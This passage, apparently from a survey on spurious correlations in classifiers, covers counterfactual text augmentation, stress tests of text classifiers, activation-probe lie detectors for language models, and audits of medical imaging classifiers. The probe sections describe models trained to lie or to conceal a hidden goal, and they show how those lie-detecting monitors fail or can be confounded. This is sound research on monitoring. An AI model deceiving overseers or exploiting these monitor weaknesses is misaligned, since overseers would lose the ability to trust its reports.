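In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) tried to automate the editing. Their program takes the words with the largest weights in a simple classifier and keeps those for which it can find a nearly identical sentence with a different word and the opposite label. For example, it pairs "It was a boring read" with "The book was great and long". The program then replaces the words it kept with antonyms and reverses the label. In one set of book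 reviews, "free" was associated with bad reviews because people complained about free books. Changing "a free book that sounded boring" to "a free book that sounded interesting" added the word to positive reviews, and its weight went from −1.41 to −0.92.

They also re-tested the human edits, using film reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. A classifier trained on the original reviews was 61.5% accurate on the edited ones. Adding automatic edits to the training data raised this to 74.4%, automatic edits based on a list of words chosen by people raised it to 85.7%, and fully human edits raised it to 86.9%. The human edits did not lower accuracy on the original test reviews (81.8% against 81.6%), but the automatic ones lowered it to 74.2%. Across three datasets, fully automatic edits raised accuracy on edited reviews by 5.5 to 13 points, and automatic edits based on the longest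 word lists raised it by 12 to 24 points.

These gains appear on test sets that people edited in the same way as the training data. A classifier could improve on such tests by learning what editors typically change, without becoming more reliable on other text. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) reported that adding edited pairs to a standard sentence-inference dataset did not make models generalise better than training on unedited data. Veitch and colleagues cite that result as a reason to doubt that models easily learn to generalise from edited examples.

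One explanation is that editors change too little. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses a linear model in which several features genuinely indicate the label but the edits change only some of them. Suppose a bad review calls a book "boring" and "badly written", and the editor replaces only "boring". The edited review is labelled positive but still contains "badly written". If many edits do this, the phrase appears equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it just as it learned to discount "free".

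Larger edits may avoid this. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to generate looser rewrites. Adding these to the training data improved sentiment classification on data from the same source and from other sources, and in some settings they worked better than the human edits.

### Strength, simplicity and separation

A planted experiment measures how a classifier responds to one particular marker, so its results carry over to natural data only if natural confounders resemble that marker. Planted markers tend to be strongly linked to the label. The marker agrees with the label in 85% of the training images in Colored MNIST, 95% in Waterbirds and 98% in much of Delzer and Bender's data, compared with 82% agreement between size and maturity in the follicle images. The uncorrected network's worst-group accuracy was 48.1% on the follicles and 1.8%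 on the brightness task with two rare groups. The strength of the link may not fully explain this difference, because the follicle data also had far more examples of the rare combinations.

Planted markers are also usually simple, such as a colour or a patch of brightness. In Delzer and Bender's blond-hair task with two rare groups, gender was as strongly linked to the label as brightness was in the corresponding brightness task. But gender is much harder to read from an image, and average group accuracy without correction was 72.7%, compared with 51.1% in the brightness task. Experiments with simple markers may therefore exaggerate how far classifiers rely on complex ones, and may also exaggerate how well corrections work. On the same blond-hair data, last-layer retraining and group-robust training each gained less than half a point, and Delzer and Bender could not recover the confounder's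 values from heat maps.

Finally, planted markers are easy to separate from the signal. In Waterbirds, the bird and the background occupy different pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When scores add this way, a new last layer can drop the background's contribution and keep the bird's. An object's texture and shape, however, share the same pixels. When the two conflicted, an ordinary image classifier classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

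A dataset with a planted confounder can also contain others. When Delzer and Bender grouped the heat maps for the tissue images, some images stood out because a black bar covered part of them. In the version with two rare groups, all of these images showed healthy tissue. For the blond-hair task, the groups often matched the background colour of the photographs. Delzer and Bender had planted neither pattern, and without labels for them they could not measure how much the networks relied on either one.

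## Stress tests of text classifiers and language-model probes

Most confounders occur naturally in the training data rather than being planted by researchers. To test whether a finished classifier relies on a suspected marker, a team varies the marker and checks whether the predictions change. Language models have made this easier for text because they can both suggest markers to test and make the edits.

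Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both steps. One of their tasks used MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The procedure has four stages:

1. A language model looks at examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains a negation.
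2. The programs run on the training data. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. Among examples that have the pattern but a different label, the researchers check whether the classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the label still fits. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the classifier's probability for the associated label reliably falls.

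Stage 2 finds an association in the data, but only stage 4 tests the arrow from marker to prediction, and their results differ. Of the ten MNLI patterns that passed stage 2, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, relied on six. Neither classifier relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold.

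The same programs can sort training examples into groups, so nobody has to label the confounder by hand. On online comments labelled toxic or harmless, retraining BERT's last layer on balanced groups found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. The patterns were found without identity labels and recovered six of the eight annotated identities, but missed "male" and "female".

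The method can find only patterns that a short program can express, which excludes topic and style. When several patterns occur in one text, the language model removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

Much recent work applies stress tests to probes. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes them as small classifiers trained on the activations of a frozen language model, which developers increasingly use to monitor models in deployment. To train a probe, researchers run texts with and without some property through the model and record its activations h at one layer, either at a single token or averaged over several. They then fit a logistic regression, whose score is w·h + b. The texts are almost always synthetic, so whoever writes them determines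 which other properties correlate with the label.

High accuracy does not show that a classifier's score measures the intended property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares the scores T and T + 0.5N, where T is the target and N is a nuisance attribute, each 0 or 1. Both scores rank every case with T = 1 above every case with T = 0, so both have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when N changes and T stays fixed.

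Klein then looked for such differences in real probes. In one setting, the probes separated biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses. The nuisance was gender, which matched the stereotype in 90% of the training texts. An automated edit swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name and left the rest unchanged. Klein measured the resulting change in score as a fraction of the gap between the average scores of surgeon and nurse biographies. On one language model, 65 probes were statistically as accurate as the best, with AUROCs around 0.998. The gender edit moved their scores by 0.09 to 0.42 of the gap, depending on the probe.

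A language model has learned the associations in ordinary text, so the reliance might come from the model rather than the probe's training data. Klein used product reviews to separate these two sources. Negative reviews contain more negations than positive ones, but first-person words such as "I" and "my" are equally common in both. Klein resampled the training reviews so that each feature agreed with the sentiment in 90% of them. The typical shift was then 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words but only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation, so the probes had picked up a link that existed only in their training data. When the features were unrelated to the label in training, the systematic shift mostly disappeared.

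It did not disappear entirely for restaurant reviews, where the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. The language model represents these opinions in similar directions, so a probe for one partly measures the other regardless of its training data.

### The graph for lie detection

Lie detection is the most studied use of probes, and the confounding there often comes from the way researchers obtain lies. A common definition of a lie is a statement that the model believes to be false. Models seldom lie unprompted, so researchers write system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, telling the model to be honest or to deceive. Let P be the system prompt, Y whether the answer is false, A the activations and Ŷ the probe's output. The arrows are

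```
P → Y,  P → A,  Y → A,  A → Ŷ
```

The path Y ← P → A → Ŷ is a backdoor path from label to prediction. The prompt corresponds to the hospital, and its traces in the activations correspond to the tag. So a probe can score well by detecting that the prompt contains an instruction to lie.

Testing on new topics does not close this path. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0. But on every topic, the lies came from the same role-play template and the honest answers from short direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) hides the system prompt from the probe. This removes the direct effect of P on A, although the prompt can still affect how the model words its reply.

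A more thorough remedy, which isn't available in the pneumonia example, is to write an answer of the researcher's choice into the model's turn and record the activations as the model processes it. Writing in the answer is called prefilling, and it amounts to do(Y).

### Holding the persona prompt fixed

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used prefilling to test existing probes. They wrote 15 system prompts that give a model a character with false beliefs, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each character they collected about 100 yes-or-no questions on which the character is wrong. Three models answered every question twice, once as the usual assistant and once in character. After human review, 1,486 questions remained, which makes 8,916 responses.

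Although an actor playing a flat-earther is not lying in the ordinary sense, Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's lies by what the default assistant would say, because users read the same false claim whatever the model's reason for making it. Some evidence suggests that the default view persists while a model plays a role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned a model to speak as historical figures. On a truth-probe scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, false claims that the figure believed rose by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model takes it to be true.

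In the original responses, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. Positivity therefore fails, and a probe that only recognised the prompt would get a perfect score. For the fixed-persona test, von Klinski and colleagues placed both the true and the false answer after the character prompt. For instance, the conspiracy theorist's prompt precedes both the claim that the government filmed the Moon landing and the assistant's reply that the landing was real.

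This cuts P → Y but has a side effect, because two other quantities depend on the prompt and the answer together: K, whether the answer complies with the instructions, and L, the probability the model assigns to the answer.

```
P → K ← Y,  K → A
P → L ← Y,  L → A
```

Under the assistant prompt, the true answer is compliant and usually more probable. Under a character prompt, it is neither. Von Klinski and colleagues call compliance and likelihood confounders, but in this graph they are effects of the label, like the colour in Colored MNIST, and the prompt decides which way the association goes. To check each one separately, they built three more tests:

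- **Likelihood.** The conversation is a quiz that awards points for false answers. After many rounds of it, the model finds the false answer more probable on every question.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree. The false answer matches the belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands square brackets, and the question is 7 + 6. The true answer is "(13)" and the false one "[11]".

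The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B and four of the probes. The Did-You-Lie probe, from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), reads the activations at the model's yes or no answer when it is asked whether it has just lied. Its training prompts told the model to be honest or to lie, and in some cases to deny the lie afterwards. The instruction-pair probe was trained on identical true statements that followed either an instruction to be honest or one to be dishonest. The paired-reply probe was trained on true and false replies to the same prompt. The last column is for a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

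| Test | Effect on the graph | Did-You-Lie | Instruction pairs | Paired replies | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer under its own prompt | none | 0.901 | 0.862 | 0.906 | 0.980 |
| Both under the character prompt | cuts P → Y, reverses the links from Y to K and L | 0.328 | 0.438 | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| Both under the assistant prompt | cuts P → Y only | 0.991 | 0.819 | 0.986 | 0.978 |
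| Likelihood | reverses the link from Y to L | 1.000 | 0.399 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Persona belief | reverses the link from Y to agreement with the persona | 0.993 | 0.747 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | reverses the link from Y to K | 0.141 | 0.170 | 0.032 | 1.000 |

The Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 with the character prompt fixed, so it usually ranked the true answer as the lie. The same probe reached 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant prompt, so prefilling itself did not cause the fall. A probe trained on true and false statements of fact in a chat format, with no prompt telling the model to lie, barely changed (0.899 to 0.885), and the paired-reply probe barely changed either. The prompt gave no information about the label in either training set, so there was no backdoor path to learn from.

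Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. In the compliance test on Llama, eight of the resulting nine scored below 0.4. The other scored 0.956, but its direction was inverted on the original responses, where it scored 0.196. Truth and compliance are exact opposites in this test, so the paired-reply probe's score of 0.032 for truth is equivalent to 0.968 for compliance. Yet this probe was among the most reliable under the character prompts, where the true answer also disobeys the instructions. Its sensitivity to a rule about brackets evidently did not extend to an instruction to play a flat-earther, so the compliance test alone is a poor guide to which probes fail on personas.

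### Training data that break the link

The researchers trained the new probe on simple facts about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical elements, in three equally weighted formats. Two were true and false statements, with and without negation. In the third, the instructions conflicted with the truth. For example, a prompt says to answer "No" to any question, then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers prefilled both answers and labelled "Yes" honest and "No" deceptive. In these examples, the model gives the false answer more than 99% of the probability it assigns to the two answers.

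Perfect scores on the tests for compliance and likelihood are unsurprising, since the training data broke exactly those links. The 0.976 on the fixed-persona test is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. Von Klinski and colleagues also changed one component of the older fact-based probe at a time:

| Version | Fixed persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last word of a bare statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
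| Reads the marker that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Adds the chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Adds questions where truth opposes the instruction | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain on the personas came from reading a different token. The instruction-conflicting questions produced almost all the gain on the compliance test and the last nine points on the personas.

On Gemma 3 27B, the new probe averaged 0.900 with the persona fixed, but scored 0.693 on a character from the Harry Potter books. Fictional characters were the hardest on all three models, perhaps because the training text describes their worlds at length. On Gemma 4 31B, the fact-based probe that was stable on Llama dropped from 0.672 to 0.215. On the same model, the Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.99 on the likelihood, belief and compliance tests. It scored 1.000 when each answer had its own prompt, but 0.171 with the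 character prompt fixed. None of the three tested links explains that failure, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain to be found.

### When two labels agree in every training example

A probe's training data may not show what the probe has learned, however many examples there are. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game that isolates this problem. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, using a letter code that changes on every trial.

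Suppose we train a truth probe on ally trials only, as someone would who had never caught the model lying. On these trials the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are the same. A probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would therefore receive identical labels and end up with identical weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so for this one probe

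```
AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)
```

Jayabahu rewarded a 9-billion-parameter model for playing the game until it gave rivals a false answer on every trial. On rival trials, the ally-trained probe at the final layer had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer. If the probe is assumed to detect truth, its score suggests that the model has learned to hide or scramble what it knows, but both scores are what we would expect if it detects the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so they still encoded which answer was true.

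By this argument, the labels cannot distinguish the two readings, but the argument does not determine which one a given probe will fit. Two other reward-trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes still ranked rival trials mostly by truth (0.815 and 0.969). Even in the models where the probe inverted at the final layer, ally-trained probes at earlier layers ranked trials perfectly by truth. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe that Jayabahu fitted for one prompt and a probe carried over from another prompt were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The same difficulty arose with the two networks that agreed on every training scan, although one had learned the tag and the other the recorded hospital.

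The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples as a probe trained on one kind, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers. The probe may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. When the model instead had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which makes simple copying a less likely explanation. But nobody could get the reward-trained models to lie reliably in that version.

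The same ambiguity occurs in less artificial data. A true statement about a city always names the right country if it is affirmative, but usually names a wrong one if it is negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on affirmative statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. Probes from middle layers worked on both. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, which usually coincides with whether the model judges it correct. When the two conflicted and the model was confident, the probes often ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected.

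Both remedies add cases in which the candidate labels differ. Jayabahu's remedy requires labelled examples of deception, which are unavailable if the model has not yet been caught deceiving. Von Klinski and colleagues' prefilled answers avoid that requirement, but training then uses replies the model would not have given.

### Probes that generalise

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play lies and tested it on three other kinds of deception, with AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained directly on those kinds of deception scored between 0.87 and 0.95. Yoo and Skapars came close to these scores by restricting the original probe to between 8 and 15 directions in the activations, chosen using labelled target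 data, while still fitting its weights on role-play. Much as Kirichenko and colleagues found for birds and backgrounds, the activations contained the signal, but the original probe gave more weight to features specific to the training data.

Text-based shortcuts work worst on lies worded identically to honest answers. One dataset in Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open-weight models, contains replies to hazardous questions, and nearly all the lies in it are denials of knowledge that the model has. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that logistic probes trained on other lies had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.14 on this dataset. Separate probes that read the model's response to a follow-up question were trained on half of the dataset and reached 0.94 to 0.95 on the other half.

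Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found that checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset for Llama, without using activations. They therefore kept only replies that read "I do not know the answer.", which left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these replies, detectors built by contrasting deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random directions for Llama and Qwen. Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on a fourth. The lies and honest denials were still replies to different questions, so differences between the questions could account for part of the separation.

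The strongest positive results come from training data built to remove shortcuts. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model should know to be false. Most end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". The reply is false if it is "Yes" after a deceptive answer or "No" after an honest one. If all four combinations of answer and reply are equally common, neither predicts the label on its own. The researchers also matched the two classes on length and number of messages. Where the model had generated its own lies, they added replies it had not generated, so that a probe could not separate the classes by whether the model had written the reply.

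They then tested their probes on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Fine-tuning had given the goal to one of them, so its denial was a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and the best probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues' probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models, but did much worse on models fine-tuned to conceal a behaviour. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and that of the instruction-pair design from 0.85 to 0.52. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 when a prompt produced one of the same concealed behaviours, so the fine-tuning was probably responsible for its drop. Hollinsworth and colleagues, by contrast, report that their probes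 work well on models fine-tuned to conceal a behaviour.

More varied and better-balanced data may explain the difference, but the best probe was also a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens, while Cooney and colleagues' probes read a single layer. Using identical denials also does not hold everything else fixed, because the two models have different weights. A model trained to pursue a goal may react to any mention of it. A probe that detected this reaction would pass the test but raise false alarms on a model that had learned about the goal without adopting it.

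## Audits of medical classifiers

Researchers cannot assign a disease to a patient the way they can write an answer into a language model's turn, so audits of medical classifiers rely mostly on records that hospitals already hold. Researchers test a classifier at a hospital that supplied none of its training data, check whether an image reveals where it was taken, balance the test cases, or edit the image. Each method provides evidence about different arrows in the causal graph.

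### Testing at another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and a network at Indiana University. The labels came from radiologists' written reports, which software read at NIH and Mount Sinai and curators read at Indiana. By these labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. The implied graph is

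```
hospital → pneumonia → Y,   hospital → Y
hospital → M → Ŷ,           pneumonia → S → Ŷ

backdoor paths:   Y ← pneumonia ← hospital → M → Ŷ
                  Y ← hospital → M → Ŷ
```

The direct arrow from hospital to label represents differences in how radiologists word their reports and how strictly the software or curators interpret them. The team trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and measured each network's AUROC on held-out patients.

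| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861 on the pooled data. In about 73% of random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient from the pool, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. In about 25%, both are from the same system, so ranking by hospital gives a tie. The network's AUCs within the two systems were only 0.733 and 0.805, so to reach 0.931 overall it must have ranked nearly all the pairs from different systems correctly.

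The score of 0.815 at Indiana is no lower than the scores within NIH and Mount Sinai, and it is higher than the scores of the two networks each trained on a single system. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The fall from 0.931 therefore shows that the pooled score overstated how well the network tells sick from healthy patients within one hospital, not that pooling the data made the network worse elsewhere.

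#### What else can change between hospitals

The single-system networks did get worse at the other large system, from 0.750 to 0.695 and from 0.802 to 0.717. Neither could have learned during training that one hospital has more pneumonia than another, so something else must explain the drop. Castro and colleagues list five kinds of shift that could, using a graph that includes the patient's true anatomy as an unobserved variable with an arrow to the image. Each kind changes a different part of the model, and the pneumonia data could contain all five.

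| Shift | What changes | In the pneumonia data |
|---|---|---|
| Population | the patients' anatomy | mean age 63 at Mount Sinai, 47 at NIH |
| Prevalence | how common the disease is | 34.2% against 1.2% |
| Manifestation | how the disease appears in the body | most Mount Sinai images show inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department |
| Acquisition | how the scanner turns a body into an image | portable scanners at Mount Sinai |
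| Annotation | how people label the same image | Mount Sinai's software counted a pneumonia that the radiologist mentioned only as a possibility |

A change in prevalence alone does not change the AUROC, because the AUROC compares a random sick patient with a random healthy one. Changes in how the disease manifests or how patients are labelled can lower it, even for a classifier that uses no marker. Suppose a classifier looks only for a lung sign that appears in 80% of severe cases, 50% of mild cases and 20% of healthy patients. Its AUROC is 0.80 at a hospital where every case is severe and 0.65 at one where every case is mild. If the first hospital has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and mislabels a tenth of them at random, the measured AUROC falls to 0.74.

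Reweighting the training cases by label corrects for a change in prevalence, while a change in labelling may require people to relabel some of the data. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for a change in manifestation without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance differs.

Two differences between datasets can together create a confounder. In Castro and colleagues' example, a research dataset contains mostly younger men scanned for prostate cancer on a high-resolution machine, while ordinary clinics see older men and use weaker machines. A model trained on data with both differences may learn that image quality predicts cancer risk, which it would not learn from either difference alone.

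Differences between hospitals in how well a commercial product performs are hard to attribute to one cause. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (2025) compares tests of a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans ordered for other reasons. In three earlier tests, the program found 82.5%, 90.7% and 95.5% of the clots, and the rates of clots among the patients were 1.3%, 4.0% and 2.2%, respectively. The evaluation suggests that the low rate of clots might explain the lowest result, but the best result did not come from the hospital with the highest rate. Prevalence alone should not change the share of clots found. Differences in clot size, scanners or labelling could, and a confounder is not needed to explain these figures.

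Results also vary with the choice of threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) set the thresholds of three breast-screening systems using only invasive cancers or only cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue. On a representative population, false positives then ranged from 8.9% below the expected rate to 41.8% above it, although the classifiers had not changed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found that machines within one country had differences in settings that probably affect how the images look, and that one manufacturer's machines were running several software versions at the same time.

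### Reading the hospital from the image

A classifier can use the hospital as a shortcut only if the image contains some trace of it. Zech and colleagues tested for such traces by training a separate network to identify where each X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differ between hospitals, but cropping them out would not have removed every trace. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

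The problem can also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, another network correctly distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. A single machine can also change over time. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026), on a technique that combines light and ultrasound, warns that sensor wear or a software update can become linked to the disease if a study enrols sick and healthy volunteers one group after the other.

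A classifier may not use a trace that another network can detect, and it is easy to confuse detecting a trace with using it. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents software for detecting shortcuts, lists among the documented cases a scanner's identity predicting hip fracture perfectly. In the study this appears to refer to, the perfect score was for predicting the scanner from the image.

Another approach starts with a suspected shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) trained networks to respond only to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast, and then checked whether they could separate COVID-19 patients from others. The networks could do this in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. That rules out sharpness and contrast as shortcuts in those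 three, but not properties for which nobody trained a detector.

### Balancing the cases

Zech and colleagues tested whether a difference in pneumonia prevalence between hospitals leads a network to use the hospital as a predictor. They drew five training sets of 20,000 cases, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

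| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on the same mix | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the pneumonia rates were equal, the hospital no longer predicted pneumonia, and the network scored about the same on inside and outside data. Every unequal split raised the inside score and lowered the outside one. This is stronger evidence for the backdoor path than the comparison of hospitals, because the scanners, the labelling and the Indiana patients stayed the same. But the outside scores are imprecise because Indiana had so few cases, and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

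Changing the training mix requires retraining. To audit a finished classifier, researchers can balance the test set instead, as Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. Their data were 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, of which 3% showed a fracture. They also had 5 facts about each patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. A fall both causes fractures and affects where a patient goes for an X-ray, which gives the graph

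```
fall → Y,   fall → department → scanner → M → Ŷ,   Y → S → Ŷ

backdoor path:   Y ← fall → department → scanner → M → Ŷ
```

All 19 patient and hospital variables could be predicted from the image better than chance. For the audit, Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and chose an equal or nearly equal number of images without fractures that had similar values for the recorded variables.

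| Images without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The confidence interval for the last figure is 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier did no better than chance once the recorded variables stopped predicting fractures. Matching only on age and sex, as some earlier work did, would not have revealed this problem.

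The classifier's design made this outcome likely. Badgeley and colleagues took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its output to the ten numbers that captured the most variation between images, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The scanner was the best single predictor of eight of the ten. A fracture is a small detail that may barely affect these numbers, especially since the images were first shrunk to 299 pixels across.

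The same test did not lower the performance of another hip fracture classifier. Gale and colleagues trained it on Australian emergency patients, with about twice as many images and a fracture rate of 12%. Their system located the hip joint, then examined it at high resolution. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both randomly chosen and matched controls. The test was weaker because there were fewer recorded variables to match on, but a score that high makes it unlikely that the classifier relied mainly on markers. Cropping to the joint probably helped too, since it removes the edges of the image, where many markers are.

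Balancing a test set removes only associations with recorded variables, and Badgeley and colleagues note that the largest public sets of medical images lack data on the scanner and the hospital's procedures. Balancing can also remove too much. If an obvious fracture leads the doctor to mark the order as a priority, priority is an effect of the fracture rather than a common cause. Matching on priority selects controls who also looked like emergencies, perhaps with other injuries, and their images may be harder to tell from fractures even for a classifier that examines only the bone. Some of the fall to 0.52 may therefore have nothing to do with markers.

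Badgeley and colleagues also simulated a doctor who combines the classifier's output with the patient's details as if they were independent evidence. The combined predictions had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model fitted to both together. The loss comes from counting their shared information twice, as in the invented hospital example.

#### Subgroups of cancer patients

Another way to hold a confounder fixed is to test the classifier separately within each of the confounder's values. Dawood, Branson and colleagues did this in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026) for classifiers meant to infer a tumour's molecular properties from microscope images, which would be cheaper and faster than a laboratory test. The audit covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers,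 according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026).

One example concerns mutations in the gene BRAF, which often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a failure to repair certain errors in DNA. A classifier that recognises MSI in the tissue can predict BRAF mutations without detecting anything specific to them. If some earlier event U in the tumour's development leads to both, the backdoor path is

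```
BRAF mutation (Y) ← U → MSI → tissue → Ŷ
```

Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), or only at high-grade breast cancers. Testing at other hospitals might not have revealed this, because the association is part of the disease and would be present there too. A patient whose tumour has one property without the other might get the wrong drug.

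For some properties, the classifiers scored just over 80%, while predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, scored about 75%. Dawood and colleagues conclude that the classifiers cannot replace molecular tests but could help decide which patients to test first. This conclusion is reasonable because a prediction that relies on MSI still identifies patients who are more likely to have the mutation.

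### Editing the image

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported classifiers that detected the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, pointed out that several of these teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. They rebuilt such a dataset, with 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015, so none of those patients could have had COVID-19. The graph is the familiar one,

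```
source → Y,   source → M → Ŷ,   Y → S → Ŷ

backdoor path:   Y ← source → M → Ŷ
```

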